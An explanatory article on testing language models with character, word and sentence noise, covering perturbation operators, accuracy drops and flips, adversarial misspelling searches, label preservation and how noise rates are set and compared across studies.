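# Character, word and sentence noise as a robustness test for language models, and how its levels are set

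## What a noise test of a language model is

A noise test measures how much a language model's answers change when its input contains errors or unfamiliar wording. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Most benchmark questions are correctly spelled and neatly phrased, but users drop letters, choose odd words and phrase the same request in many ways. A noise test imitates some of these errors and variations to check whether the model's benchmark score drops.

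The experimenter starts with items that have a reference answer and picks an operator, a rule that makes one kind of change, such as swapping two neighbouring letters. The experimenter then sets a rate, such as one word in ten, and applies the operator to make an altered copy of each item. Each deliberate change is called a perturbation. The model answers both copies under the same settings, and the experimenter compares the answers. Because both sets contain the same items, a difference in score cannot come from one set having harder questions than the other. Repeating the comparison while raising the rate step by step is called a sweep.

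*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) illustrates its operators with short questions such as "How many hearts does an octopus have?" A typing-error operator might turn this into "How many haerts does an octopus have?" A synonym operator might produce "How many hearts does an octopus possess?", and a program that rewrites whole sentences might return "What is the number of hearts in an octopus?" A person would give the correct answer, three, to all four versions. If the model answers three to the original but two to the version with "haerts", the typo has caused it to get the item wrong.

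### Why a typo changes more than a letter

These edits look about equally mild on the page, but they reach the model in quite different forms. Most language models work on tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, rather than on letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A common way to build that vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes as grouping pairs of tokens that frequently appear together and encoding each pair as a new token. After many thousands of these merges, common words have their own tokens, while rare strings remain in pieces.

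"Hearts" may well be a single token, while "haerts", which almost nobody writes, might be split into "ha", "er" and "ts" (the exact split depends on the tokenizer). Swapping two letters would then replace one familiar token with three unrelated ones, which is called fragmentation. Substituting "possess" also changes the input, but only from one ordinary word to another, and the reworded sentence consists entirely of ordinary tokens in a new order.

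Sperduti and Moreo report a small study by Benamar and colleagues (2022), who took 100 misspelled words from each of three French text collections and compared their tokens with those of the correct forms in two French language models. The average similarity was 39 per cent for medical text, 27 for emails and 19 for legal text, where 100 per cent means that the vectors for the two forms point the same way. Retokenization also complicates comparisons inside the model. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, point out that after typos or synonym swaps, the tokens of the two versions may no longer line up position by position. Experiments inside the model are needed to determine how far fragmentation itself causes wrong answers.

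### Accuracy drop, relative drop and flips

The usual result of a noise test is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the clean items minus accuracy on the perturbed ones, in percentage points. Dividing it by the clean accuracy gives the relative drop. The two are easy to confuse. In Moradi and Samwald's experiments, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 93.1 at sorting questions by type and 60.5 after common misspellings were added. That is a drop of 32.6 points, or a relative drop of 35 per cent. Sperduti and Moreo's survey describes this as a "loss of 33% accuracy", which could mean either kind of drop.

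Both figures hide something. Consider ten invented items, which a model answers once clean, once with a typo and once with a synonym:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 70% |
| Typo | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | 70% |
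| Synonym | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 50% |

With the typo, accuracy stays at 70 per cent, so the accuracy drop is zero. But items 6 and 7 have gone from right to wrong, and items 8 and 9 from wrong to right. An item that changes in either direction is a flip, so the typo has flipped four answers in ten. The synonym lowers accuracy by 20 points (a relative drop of about 29 per cent) but flips only two answers. The typo therefore makes individual answers less stable than the synonym does, even though it doesn't lower accuracy.

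If noise changes *b* out of *n* answers from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the accuracy drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and the share of flips is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. The share of flips is never smaller than the drop and can be much larger. A user who gets a wrong answer because of a typo doesn't benefit when another user's typo corrects a different answer.

Real models change in both directions. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared responses before and after edits such as spelling mistakes, inserted emojis and disrupted grammar, and found that some responses improved, though many more got worse. Its robustness score is the share of items on which the model's response stays the same. On questions with reference answers, the score ranged from 88.78 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B to 99.36 per cent for three models, including GPT-4o-mini.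 Mixtral's response therefore changed on about eleven items in a hundred, but the number of flips may be lower because a model can move from one wrong answer to another.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the edits. Language models usually choose each next token partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. When it is above zero, a model can give different answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but they report that the platform did not permit this for nine of their nineteen models. They left those nine out of their comparison on open-ended questions but kept them in the comparison on questions with reference answers, where chance can still occasionally change an answer. An experimenter can check for this by running the clean items twice. If three answers in a hundred change without any edit,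 four changes after a typo is added are little evidence that the typo had an effect.

### Random and adversarial noise

The procedure so far picks both the word and the edit at random. It therefore estimates the model's average accuracy under a stated distribution of edits, such as one random letter swap per question. That score may not hold for a different distribution, such as slips onto a neighbouring key.

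Adversarial noise comes from a search for edits that hurt the model. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, define robustness against such a search by the worst case. Count an answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong; then

*robustness = the average over all items of the lowest score that any permitted edit produces.*

Under adversarial noise, a model succeeds on an item only if it answers correctly after every permitted edit. Suppose a sentence allows 200 one-letter edits and the model answers correctly after 198 of them. The model scores 99 per cent on that sentence under random noise and zero under adversarial noise, and both scores are correct.

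The gap is large in practice. Pruthi and colleagues tested models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They edited only words of four letters or more, left out very common words, and tried one edit after another until the label changed. One well-chosen character edit cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used model of the time, from 90.3 per cent to 45.8 per cent. Two edits cut it to 24.6 per cent, and the true worst case may be lower still, because the search did not try every pair of edits. A weaker model that read only whole words started at 79.2 per cent and kept 58.6 per cent after one edit. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this reversal to the input format. The whole-word model treats nearly every misspelling as the same "unknown word", whereas a model that reads word pieces receives a different input for each misspelling, which gives an attacker more inputs to try.

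*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) made the search take much less computation by using the model's gradients, which indicate how its error would respond to a small change at each point of the input. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to estimate which single letter substitution would do the most harm. Against a news classifier, the search needed to change 4.18 per cent of the characters on average, and it did far more damage than an attack that tried random letters.

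Chan and colleagues later ran a more controlled comparison. They used a HotFlip-style search to replace tokens at randomly chosen positions, then put random tokens at exactly the positions the search had changed, so only the choice of replacement differed. They measured negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model predicts a text less well. For GPT-2, it was 3.92 on clean text and, at a 30 per cent setting, 8.52 with random replacements and 11.03 with searched ones. The order was the same in all six models they tried, though these are small, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

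For a spam filter, the worst case matters most, because spammers misspell words deliberately. The average under a realistic distribution of typos is a better guide for a person asking about octopuses, who is not searching for the one typo in 200 that defeats the model. BERT's 45.8 per cent is a worst-case figure, so it does not mean that a stray typo would have halved its accuracy.

### Label preservation

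These scores are meaningful only if the reference answer is still correct after the edit, a condition called label preservation. Ebrahimi and colleagues give a clear example of an edit that violates it. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so the model should change its answer. A test that kept the old label would reward a model for missing the difference and penalize a model that caught it.

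The octopus question can go wrong in the same way. A thesaurus may list "centre" as a synonym for "heart", but the answer to "How many centres does an octopus have?" is not three. Whether a label stays correct also depends on the task. In Moradi and Samwald's data, the model only had to name the type of answer a question calls for. Deleting "octopus" leaves that type as a number, even though the question itself can no longer be answered.

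Edits that invalidate reference answers can lower a model's measured accuracy even when the noise does not affect the model. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of items correctly and the edits do not affect it. If one edited item in ten no longer has a valid reference answer, and the model's replies to those items all count as errors, its measured accuracy falls to 81 per cent.

How often noise destroys a text's meaning or changes its correct label depends heavily on the operator, or type of edit. Moradi and Samwald showed altered texts to 20 people, who judged that 94 per cent of those with letter-level edits, repeated words or changed verb forms were understandable and kept their meaning. Of the texts with deleted words, synonyms, negation or changed word order, only 39 per cent still made sense and fitted the label; 12 per cent made sense but needed a new label, and 49 per cent had become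 meaningless. Moradi and Samwald therefore had annotators check the deletions, synonyms and negations by hand, at about a minute per text, until they had 200 usable texts for each dataset. They did not filter the texts with changed word order, so BERT's fall from 90.4 to 74.5 on those texts may come partly from questions that people could not understand either. However, the 39 per cent is an average over four operators, and the share for changed word order alone may have been higher.

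Searching for edits that make a model fail increases the risk of changing the correct answer, since an unrestricted search would quickly find swaps such as "bad" for "good". When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between close synonyms of the same part of speech, they could produce just 41 successful attacks, about 2 per cent of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. Character attacks preserve sentiment more easily. Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 edited reviews that had fooled the model, and 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews.

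### History

The early results come from systems that are now obsolete, so they are of little use for judging current models. Concern about noise developed slowly. Sperduti and Moreo recount a 2007 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which errors in up to 40 per cent of the words did less harm than expected to programs that sorted documents by topic. Those programs counted words, and enough undamaged ones remained. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) changed opinion by testing translation systems on misspelled text, with both artificial errors and errors that people had made. The output was scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. One German-to-English system fell from 34.22 to 3.39 when every word of four or more letters had two inner letters swapped, and to 0.61 when every word contained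 a keyboard slip. Hardly anyone makes that many errors, but Belinkov and Bisk also varied the share of altered words and found substantial losses at low rates.

HotFlip and the work of Pruthi and colleagues extended noise tests to text classifiers and to worst cases. In 2021, Moradi and Samwald returned to random noise and widened the tests to four models, five tasks and fourteen noise operators. A single character-level edit per text lowered scores by 7.8 to 18.4 points, averaged over the operators. Further edits had a much smaller effect. For example, when BERT sorted questions by type, its score fell by 15.8 points with one edit per text and by 18.3 with up to four. All these experiments used models trained for a single task, and in most experiments the model's output was a label or a score.

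Prompted models take their task from an instruction in ordinary language, so a noise test can now alter the instruction as well as the material. The answer may also be a paragraph with no single correct form. For such answers, Huang and colleagues used a second language model as judge and counted how often it called the clean and perturbed responses a tie. The shares ranged from 51.54 to 71.35 per cent, well below the same models' scores on questions with reference answers. Part of that gap probably comes from the measure, since two acceptable summaries can differ enough for a judge to prefer one. Sperduti and Moreo observe that papers on misspellings became fewer as large language models arrived. New methods for resisting misspellings have been especially scarce, which they attribute to the cost of experiments, and much of the newer work is analyses and benchmarks.

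## Character, word and sentence edits, and why tests arrange them in levels

A tester who wants to damage a prompt has many operators to choose from: Tran (2026), in *perturber*, catalogues 68 in a software library from IBM. Most papers sort their operators into levels by the unit of language that the edit changes, usually characters, words and sentences. One question is enough to show how the common ones work:

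"How many days a week does the nurse work if she rests on Sunday and Monday?"

The correct answer, which each edit should preserve, is five.

### Character edits

A character edit changes the spelling of a word. Apart from the scanning error, all these examples start from "nurse":

| Operator | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-key replacement | Replace a letter by a neighbour on the keyboard | nutse |
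| Insertion | Add a random letter inside the word | nurkse |
| Deletion | Remove a letter | nuse |
| Transposition | Swap two neighbouring letters | nusre |
| Inner shuffle | Reorder all letters except the first and last | nsure |
| Full shuffle | Reorder all letters | srneu |
| Vowel removal | Remove the vowels | nrs |
| Look-alike character | Replace a letter by a similar shape | nur5e |
| Invisible character | Add characters that do not show on screen | looks like "nurse" |
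| Scanning error | Confuse shapes as text-scanning software does | "many" becomes "rnany" |

Details of the edit rules affect how readable the edited text is. Moradi and Samwald never delete the first or last letter of a word. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, include the inner shuffle because people can still read a word whose first and last letters stay in place. They add the full shuffle for completeness and do not expect people to read it well.

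Edit distance, a common measure of the size of such an edit, is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into the other. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) counts a replacement, deletion or insertion as distance 1 and a swap as distance 2. "Nuse" is therefore closer to "nurse" than "nusre" is, although a fast typist can swap two letters in a single slip.

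Operator names are less standard than the table suggests. The *Perturbations* page in the documentation of H2O Eval Studio, a testing tool, defines random deletion as replacing a character with "X", which most papers would call a replacement. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses "insert" for putting a space into a word, but the version of its attack in *TextAttack* (2020), a library of attacks on language models, inserts a random character.

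The meaning of "typo" varies most of all. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) apply a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion, one after the other, to every word they select, turning "world" into "w0adl" in their example. Moradi and Samwald's typing-error operators make only one such change to a word. Tran built the library partly because results for "typos" in different studies may refer to different edits.

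Character edits damage the spelling and therefore the tokens. Word order, grammar and the facts of the question stay as they were, so a reader who recovers the word recovers everything. Look-alike and invisible characters separate the two kinds of damage most sharply. A Cyrillic "е" looks the same as a Latin one, yet the model receives a different character. Zhuo and colleagues rate both invisible characters and the full shuffle as strong damage to the tokens, but the invisible characters have no effect on a human reader and the full shuffle leaves text that people can hardly read. (Invisible characters can also spell out a hidden instruction. Tran marks such edits as outside the scope of a noise test because they change the task.)

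A typo breaks label preservation when it produces another word. The letters "r" and "t" are neighbours on the keyboard, so one slip turns "rests" into "tests", which a spelling checker would not flag. A nurse who tests on Sunday and Monday is presumably working, so the answer is no longer five. Numbers are at similar risk, because a reader who sees 13 cannot tell that it was meant to be 12.

Testers respond by declaring some parts of the text protected strings, which the operator may not change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) keeps typos out of equations and mathematical expressions. Zhuo and colleagues edit only words made up entirely of three or more English letters, which protects all digits. Neither rule would prevent an edit from turning one real word into another, such as "rests" into "tests".

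### Word edits

A word edit changes which words stand in the sentence, or where the gaps between them fall:

| Operator | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Replace a word by one of similar meaning | if she relaxes on Sunday |
| Deletion | Remove a word | How many days week does |
| Repetition | Write a word twice | the nurse nurse work |
| Random replacement | Replace a word by an unrelated one | does the copper work |
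| Word order | Reorder a few neighbouring words | if rests she on Sunday |
| Merging | Remove the space between two words | does thenurse work |
| Splitting | Put a space inside a word | does the nur se work |

Most of these edits leave the spelling intact but change which words appear or where. Merging and splitting are exceptions because they keep every letter in its original order and change only the spacing.

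For random replacement, Chan and colleagues add a fourth level, the token. Their word operator replaces the text between two spaces, while their token operator replaces one of the model's tokens with any other token in its vocabulary. A token may be part of a word or a punctuation mark. Token edits suit experiments on a model's internals, but they are harder to compare across models because tokenizers differ.

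Labels are hardest to preserve when words are replaced with synonyms, because every method of finding synonyms makes errors. Moradi and Samwald took theirs from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Another method represents each word as a vector learned from the contexts in which it occurs, and takes the words with the nearest vectors as synonyms. Li and colleagues found that this can make "better" the nearest neighbour of "worst", since the two occur in similar sentences. They switched to GloVe, another set of vectors, and kept each word's five nearest neighbours. GloVe also learns from which words occur together, so the risk of choosing opposites probably remains.

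A synonym may also fit only another sense of the word, as when "centre" replaces the octopus's "heart". In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report an attack that changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". "Answer" and "address" are near-synonyms as verbs, since a speaker can answer or address a question, but here both are nouns.

The effect of deletion depends on which words the operator may remove. Deleting "a" from the nurse question does no harm, but deleting "rests" destroys it. Moradi and Samwald deleted any word at random. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) describes a milder operator that mainly targets a list of 508 filler words, such as "also" and "actually". Tran removes stop words (very common words like "the") but keeps question words, negations and words that carry logic.

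These choices probably help explain why two studies got different results. Moradi and Samwald's readers found about half of the texts with certain word edits meaningless. Romanou and colleagues checked 2,400 questions with typos, deleted stop words, merged words or split words, and found only five that had lost crucial information. In those five, the edits affected words that express a relation, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" or "to" between two quantities.

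The method of judging may also explain some of the difference. The count of five comes from GPT-5, which agreed with human annotators on 94 per cent of the cases both judged. A model that is good at reconstructing damaged text could judge damage too leniently, although the agreement with people limits how large that effect can be.

Some word operators are meant to change the correct answer. Moradi and Samwald insert or remove "not", and *Perturbations* lists an operator that replaces words with their antonyms. These edits test whether a model responds to a change in meaning, so they need new reference answers.

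### Sentence edits

A sentence edit rewrites the whole question or adds material around it:

| Operator | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Say the same thing in other words | The nurse takes Sunday and Monday off. On how many days of the week is she at work? |
| Syntactic rewriting | Keep the words but change the structure | If she rests on Sunday and Monday, how many days a week does the nurse work? |
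| Irrelevant sentence | Add a statement with no bearing on the answer | ...on Sunday and Monday? The hospital has a blue door. |
| Filler phrase | Add words that carry no content | I was just wondering, if you don't mind, how many days a week... |

Paraphrasing and syntactic rewriting change the grammar and often the vocabulary. Adding irrelevant sentences leaves the original wording intact but disrupts the discourse, making it harder to see how the sentences connect and which ones matter. These edits introduce no spelling errors, and they shouldn't change the facts or what the question asks for.

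A paraphrase can drop a condition and still read well. "On how many days a week does the nurse work if Sunday is her day off?" is a fluent question with the answer six. A reader would have to compare it with the original to see that it is defective, whereas a typo like "nutse" is obvious on its own. An added sentence such as "She is on holiday this week" can also cause problems, because it looks like background but makes the answer doubtful.

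Sentence edits are also harder to reproduce. A program that swaps letters makes the same swaps each time it starts from the same seed, the number that fixes its random choices. Tran confirmed this over 20 repeats with five seeds for all 63 rule-based operators, including copies of some from *Brittlebench*. The 16 operators that use a language model to rewrite the text are not guaranteed to produce the same output each time. Two laboratories that use the same paraphrase operator may therefore end up with different test questions unless they share the rewritten texts.

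### What testers gain from levels

One reason to test level by level is that the levels may require different abilities. To answer a misspelled question, a model has to recover a word from unfamiliar tokens. After a synonym swap, it has to know that two words mean the same thing. A paraphrase requires it to find the same relations in a new sentence structure, and an added irrelevant sentence requires it to ignore that sentence.

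Moradi and Samwald's results support this. They compared ELMo, an older model that builds its words from characters, with XLNet, which learned to predict words in shuffled order. On sorting questions by type, inserted letters lowered ELMo's score by 4.4 points and XLNet's by 13.9, while changed word order lowered ELMo's by 21.9 and XLNet's by 8.9. Averaged over the two edits, the drops are about 13 and 11 points, which obscures the models' nearly opposite weaknesses. The pattern is what one would expect from their designs, though other differences between the models may also contribute.

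Separate levels also help to locate a failure. If accuracy falls after typos but not after paraphrases, a spelling corrector in front of the model might help, but it would have nothing to correct if accuracy falls only after paraphrases. Locating a failure this way requires each test to change only one thing. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) has a condition that swaps characters within words and then deletes some of the words, so a change in the output could come from either operation. The order of operations can matter too. In Tran's example, "hello world" becomes "HelloWorld" if the program capitalizes before merging, but "Helloworld" if it merges first.

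Levels can also show readers what a test covers. The question edits in *LANTERN* (2026) act on characters and words, so readers shouldn't expect them to show how a model handles rewording. But labels can mislead, as the two "sentence-level" attacks that Zhu and colleagues use do not reword anything. One adds phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of the prompt, and the other adds a string of ten random letters and digits. Rewording comes under a separate "semantic" level. *PromptBench* (2023), a library that uses the same four levels, presents them as imitations of common user errors and expressions, including "different sentence constructions", although few users end a request with ten random characters.

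### Why the levels are not a scale of severity

The evidence is poor that an edit is more difficult when it changes more text. The levels look like steps from mild to severe because characters make up words and words make up sentences. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* infers difficulty from the amount of change when it describes paraphrasing as "more challenging" because it can substantially change grammar and vocabulary.

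Model scores do not follow the supposed order. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, word replacements did the most harm and added sentences the least. Romanou and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under its most harmful character or word edit and 0.4 under its most harmful paraphrase.

Human judgements do not follow it either. Zhu and colleagues asked five people whether altered prompts kept their meaning, and at least 85 per cent were acceptable. One acceptable prompt kept its meaning despite containing "Lool" for "tool", "deciRe" for "decide" and "grammXatically". An unacceptable one had no misspellings but asked the model to "prescribes your rebuttal" instead of "provide your response".

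Tran measured how closely visible change in a text tracks change in its meaning. A language model judged whether 313 pairs of original and edited texts had the same meaning, and the program computed the edit distance of each pair relative to its length. The correlation between edit distance and "same meaning" verdicts was −0.37, so larger edits lost the meaning somewhat more often, but edit distance was a weak guide. The pairs came from only six source texts. The judge may also have given character edits low marks partly because it had trouble with misspelled words that people would read easily.

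Many edits also act at two levels. Typing "tests" for "rests" is a keyboard slip that replaces one word with another. Tran classes the confusion of "their" and "there" as a word edit, although a writer can produce it by mistyping. Moradi and Samwald count "do" for "does" as a word edit, but the program could make the same change by deleting two letters. A level therefore describes the rule the program follows, and does not show whether the model made an error because it could not recover the spelling or because it read a different word.

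The overlap affects published results. Zhu and colleagues list the TextBugger attack as character-level, but it uses whichever of five changes hurts the model most, one of which replaces a whole word with a near neighbour. They mostly adopted the settings of the recipe in *TextAttack*, which includes that word replacement. Some of the damage they attribute to character edits may come from replaced words.

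Paraphrases can also make a question easier. In one original prompt, Zhu and colleagues tell the model to act as a mathematics instructor and "calculate the answer to the following problem". After translation, the prompt reads "Compute the result of", followed by the problem. The new version is shorter and more direct, so doing well on it doesn't show that a model can cope with awkward wording.

A language model that writes the paraphrases may simplify them in the same way. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o and found that its paraphrases sometimes raised scores, by about three points for Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that models may be robust to rewording, or that the paraphrasing model may standardize the language into the kind of text other models handle best. About 98 per cent of three annotators' quality ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, but a faithful paraphrase can still be easier than the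 original. Romanou and colleagues also cite Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2024), who found that instructions reworded by people consistently lowered performance. This fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the earlier study used other models and reworded the instruction, not the question. Giving the same models human and machine paraphrases of the same questions would be a better test.

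### Other ways to classify the edits

Eger and Benz divide edits into low-level and high-level attacks. Low-level attacks corrupt the spelling but leave text that people can decipher. High-level attacks, such as synonyms and paraphrases, keep the text well formed. They consider low-level attacks more realistic on social media, because someone who wants to get past a filter can easily misspell a word, but needs to know a good deal about the model to find a synonym that fools it. This argument applies to attackers, not to ordinary users, who often choose synonyms without trying to fool a model.

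The division has gaps. "The nurse nurse work" contains no misspelling but isn't well formed. Zhuo and colleagues also use "high-level" more broadly, to include changes to task-relevant information and to the structure of a problem. These edits can change the correct answer, so a "high-level" edit doesn't necessarily preserve the label.

Romanou and colleagues group edits by the part of the prompt they affect. Word manipulation changes the question's words and spacing, padding adds characters at both ends, and augmentation adds content such as a persona or an emotional phrase. Their last group, paraphrasing, is defined by the kind of edit instead.

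The same typo can have different effects depending on where it appears in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues edit the instruction, while *LANTERN* edits the question. The same instruction usually accompanies every item in a test, so one harmful typo in it can lower the score on the whole set. Typos in the questions vary from item to item, so the harmful ones average out with the harmless ones. A result for "character-level noise" is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states which part of the prompt was edited.

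An extra space shows how far the classifications diverge:

| Where the space goes | By linguistic unit | Low or high level | Romanou and colleagues | Tran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a word ("nur se") | character | low | word manipulation | word level |
| Between two words | character | low | word manipulation | word level or formatting |
| After the last word | character or sentence | low | padding | padding |

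The first row follows published definitions. Li and colleagues count a space inserted inside a word as a character edit, and Eger and Benz include spaces among the symbols that their low-level attacks insert into words. Li and colleagues limit the edit to words of fewer than six letters because a longer word might split into two real ones (although their own examples include "f oolish"). The other entries under linguistic unit and low or high level extend those definitions to cases the papers don't cover. A space after the last word could count as a sentence edit because Zhu and colleagues add other meaningless characters there in their sentence-level edits.

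Even a single catalogue can put nearly identical edits in different categories. Tran classifies doubled spaces between words as formatting and longer runs of spaces as word-level edits, while describing the two as alike. An average over the word-level edits would therefore include longer runs of spaces, along with British spellings and wrong homophones, but not doubled spaces.

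## How low, medium and high noise are set

Noise levels, like the names of the edits, are not standardized. A label such as "low" stands for a number the experimenter picked, and it means little unless the reader knows that number and what it counts.

The numbers vary widely across recent tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MULTYPO, a program that puts typing errors into text in twelve languages. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops apostrophes or accents from French questions, or replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts keyboard slips, swapped letters and fillers such as "um" into reasoning questions. (This Zhu is not the lead author of *PromptRobust*.) *Are Large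 Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) misspells, swaps and replaces words in open questions. *Large Language Model Sensitivity to Data Perturbations in Radiology Report Classification* (Sorin, Collins and Korfiatis) adds noise to 2,200 hospital reports.

The table compares their levels with those of three studies from the earlier sections. Its last column shows what each setting amounts to in a prompt of 40 five-letter words.

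| Study | What the number counts | Levels | In a 40-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eger and Benz | words | 20, 50, 80% | up to 8, 20, 32 words |
| Zhao and colleagues | typos, relative to the number of words | 10, 40, 70% | 4, 16, 28 typos |
| Yu and colleagues | words | 5, 10% (apostrophes 2.5, 5%) | 2, 4 words (apostrophes 1, 2) |
| Zhu and colleagues (2026) | words | 5, 10, 20, 30% | 2, 4, 8, 12 words |
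| Chan and colleagues | characters, words or tokens, depending on the operator | 5, 30, 50% | 10, 60, 100 letters, or 2, 12, 20 words |
| Wang and colleagues | "the sentence" | 10, 20, 33% | 4, 8, 13 words, if the rate counts words |
| Moradi and Samwald | edits per text | at most 1, 2, 3, 4 | at most 1, 2, 3, 4 edits |
| Sorin and colleagues | characters removed per report | 20, 30, 60, 120 | does not convert |
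| | symbols inserted per report | 3, 9, 12, 24, 64 | does not convert |
| | words shuffled per report | 10, 30, 50 | does not convert |

One study's low level can add more noise than another's high level. Eger and Benz edit up to 20 per cent of the words at their low level, twice the share that Yu and colleagues edit at their high level. In a 40-word prompt, Moradi and Samwald's heaviest setting and Zhao and colleagues' lightest both make four edits.

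Fixed counts are hard to compare with rates unless the study also gives the length of its texts. Removing 120 characters deletes 12 per cent of a 1,000-character report but 4 per cent of a 3,000-character one, and Sorin and colleagues do not state how long their reports were. Even within one dataset, a fixed count alters a larger share of a short item than of a long one. One typo affects 14 per cent of the words in the seven-word octopus question but 2.5 per cent of those in a 40-word prompt.

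Percentages suit edits that a program can repeat word by word. A paraphrase replaces the whole question at once, so a paraphrase test has no obvious low or high setting. Chan and colleagues handle a similar problem with word order by using the rate to set the length of the stretch of tokens they shuffle.

### What a rate does to a text

Five per cent of characters is a much heavier dose than five per cent of words. If each letter has a chance *c* of being edited, independently of the others, a word of *L* letters stays intact only if every one of its letters does. The chance of that is (1 − *c*)^*L*, so

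*share of words with at least one edit = 1 − (1 − c)^L.*

At a 5 per cent character rate, a five-letter word survives with probability 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent, and the noise therefore touches about 23 per cent of such words. The same formula gives the other values:

| Character rate | 3-letter words touched | 5-letter words touched | 10-letter words touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
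| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

Chan and colleagues' lightest character noise therefore damages more words than the French benchmark's heaviest setting. A character rate of 30 per cent leaves about one five-letter word in six intact. Damaging only 5 per cent of five-letter words would require a rate of about 1 per cent.

Character noise also damages long words more often than short ones. At a 5 per cent rate, "the" has a 14 per cent chance of damage and "discharged" a 40 per cent chance. Long words tend to carry more of a question's content, so character noise probably hits informative words more often than word noise that damages the same share of words overall.

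If each word has a 5 per cent chance of being edited, a 12-word question has about a 54 per cent chance (0.95^12) of staying unchanged. That chance falls to 13 per cent for 40 words and below 1 per cent for 100 words.

Items that receive no edits reduce the measured drop in accuracy. Suppose that any edit lowers a model's accuracy by 10 points. In a set of 12-word questions at a 5 per cent word rate, 46 per cent of the items contain an edit, so the measured drop is 4.6 points. On 100-word questions the same model would show a drop of almost 10 points, and it would seem to have more trouble with long prompts. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by reporting the drop for the edited items as well as for the whole set.

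### From a rate to a number of edits

Five per cent of 12 words is 0.6 of a word, and no program can edit 0.6 of a word. The rule that turns the fraction into a whole number changes the test considerably for short texts:

| Rule | Edits in a 12-word question at 5% | Average word rate | Questions left clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draw for each word | none (54%), one (34%), two or more (12%) | 5% | 54% |
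| Fixed count, rounded down | none | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed count, rounded to the nearest whole number | one | 8.3% | 0% |
| Random rounding | one (60%) or none (40%) | 5% | 40% |

Independent draws are simple and match the target rate on average, but the number of edits varies from copy to copy. Chan and colleagues use them for their random substitutions. For the search-based attack in the same study, they choose a fixed number of positions, rounded down, and keep a replacement only if it makes the model's predictions worse, so the stated rate is the maximum share of positions edited.

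A fixed count removes most of the variation but introduces a rounding error. Zhao and colleagues multiply the rate by the number of words and round to the nearest whole number. At their 10 per cent level, every text of 6 to 14 words receives exactly one typo, so the actual rate ranges from one word in six to one in fourteen.

With random rounding, if the target is 0.6 of an edit, the program makes one edit with probability 0.6 and none otherwise. The average number of edits therefore matches the target, and no text is more than one edit away from it. Yu and colleagues use this rule with fixed seeds.

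The nominal rate is the rate the experimenter sets, and the realized rate is the rate measured in the finished text. In the French benchmark the two nearly agree. The average shares of edited words were 4.99 and 9.96 per cent for accents, 5.00 and 10.14 for keyboard slips, and 2.50 and 5.10 for apostrophes. The rates are this close partly because Yu and colleagues left out questions with too few editable words. As a result, the benchmark contains fewer very short questions than its source datasets.

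Wang and colleagues print an example in which the nominal rates do not match the actual changes. The original question, "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", has eight words. At level 1, which nominally changes 10 per cent of the sentence, the swapped-word and synonym versions are identical to the original. At level 3, nominally 33 per cent, the synonym operator changes one word, the swap operator moves four, and the misspelling operator alters six. The misspelled version reads "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?"

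Rounding down probably explains the unchanged versions, since 10 per cent of eight words is 0.8. Wang and colleagues scored answers with a reward model, a second model trained to rate how helpful an answer is. Llama-7B's answers averaged 22.6 both on clean questions and after level-1 swaps. If many of the other questions were as short as the example, much of that apparent robustness may come from questions that the operator left unchanged.

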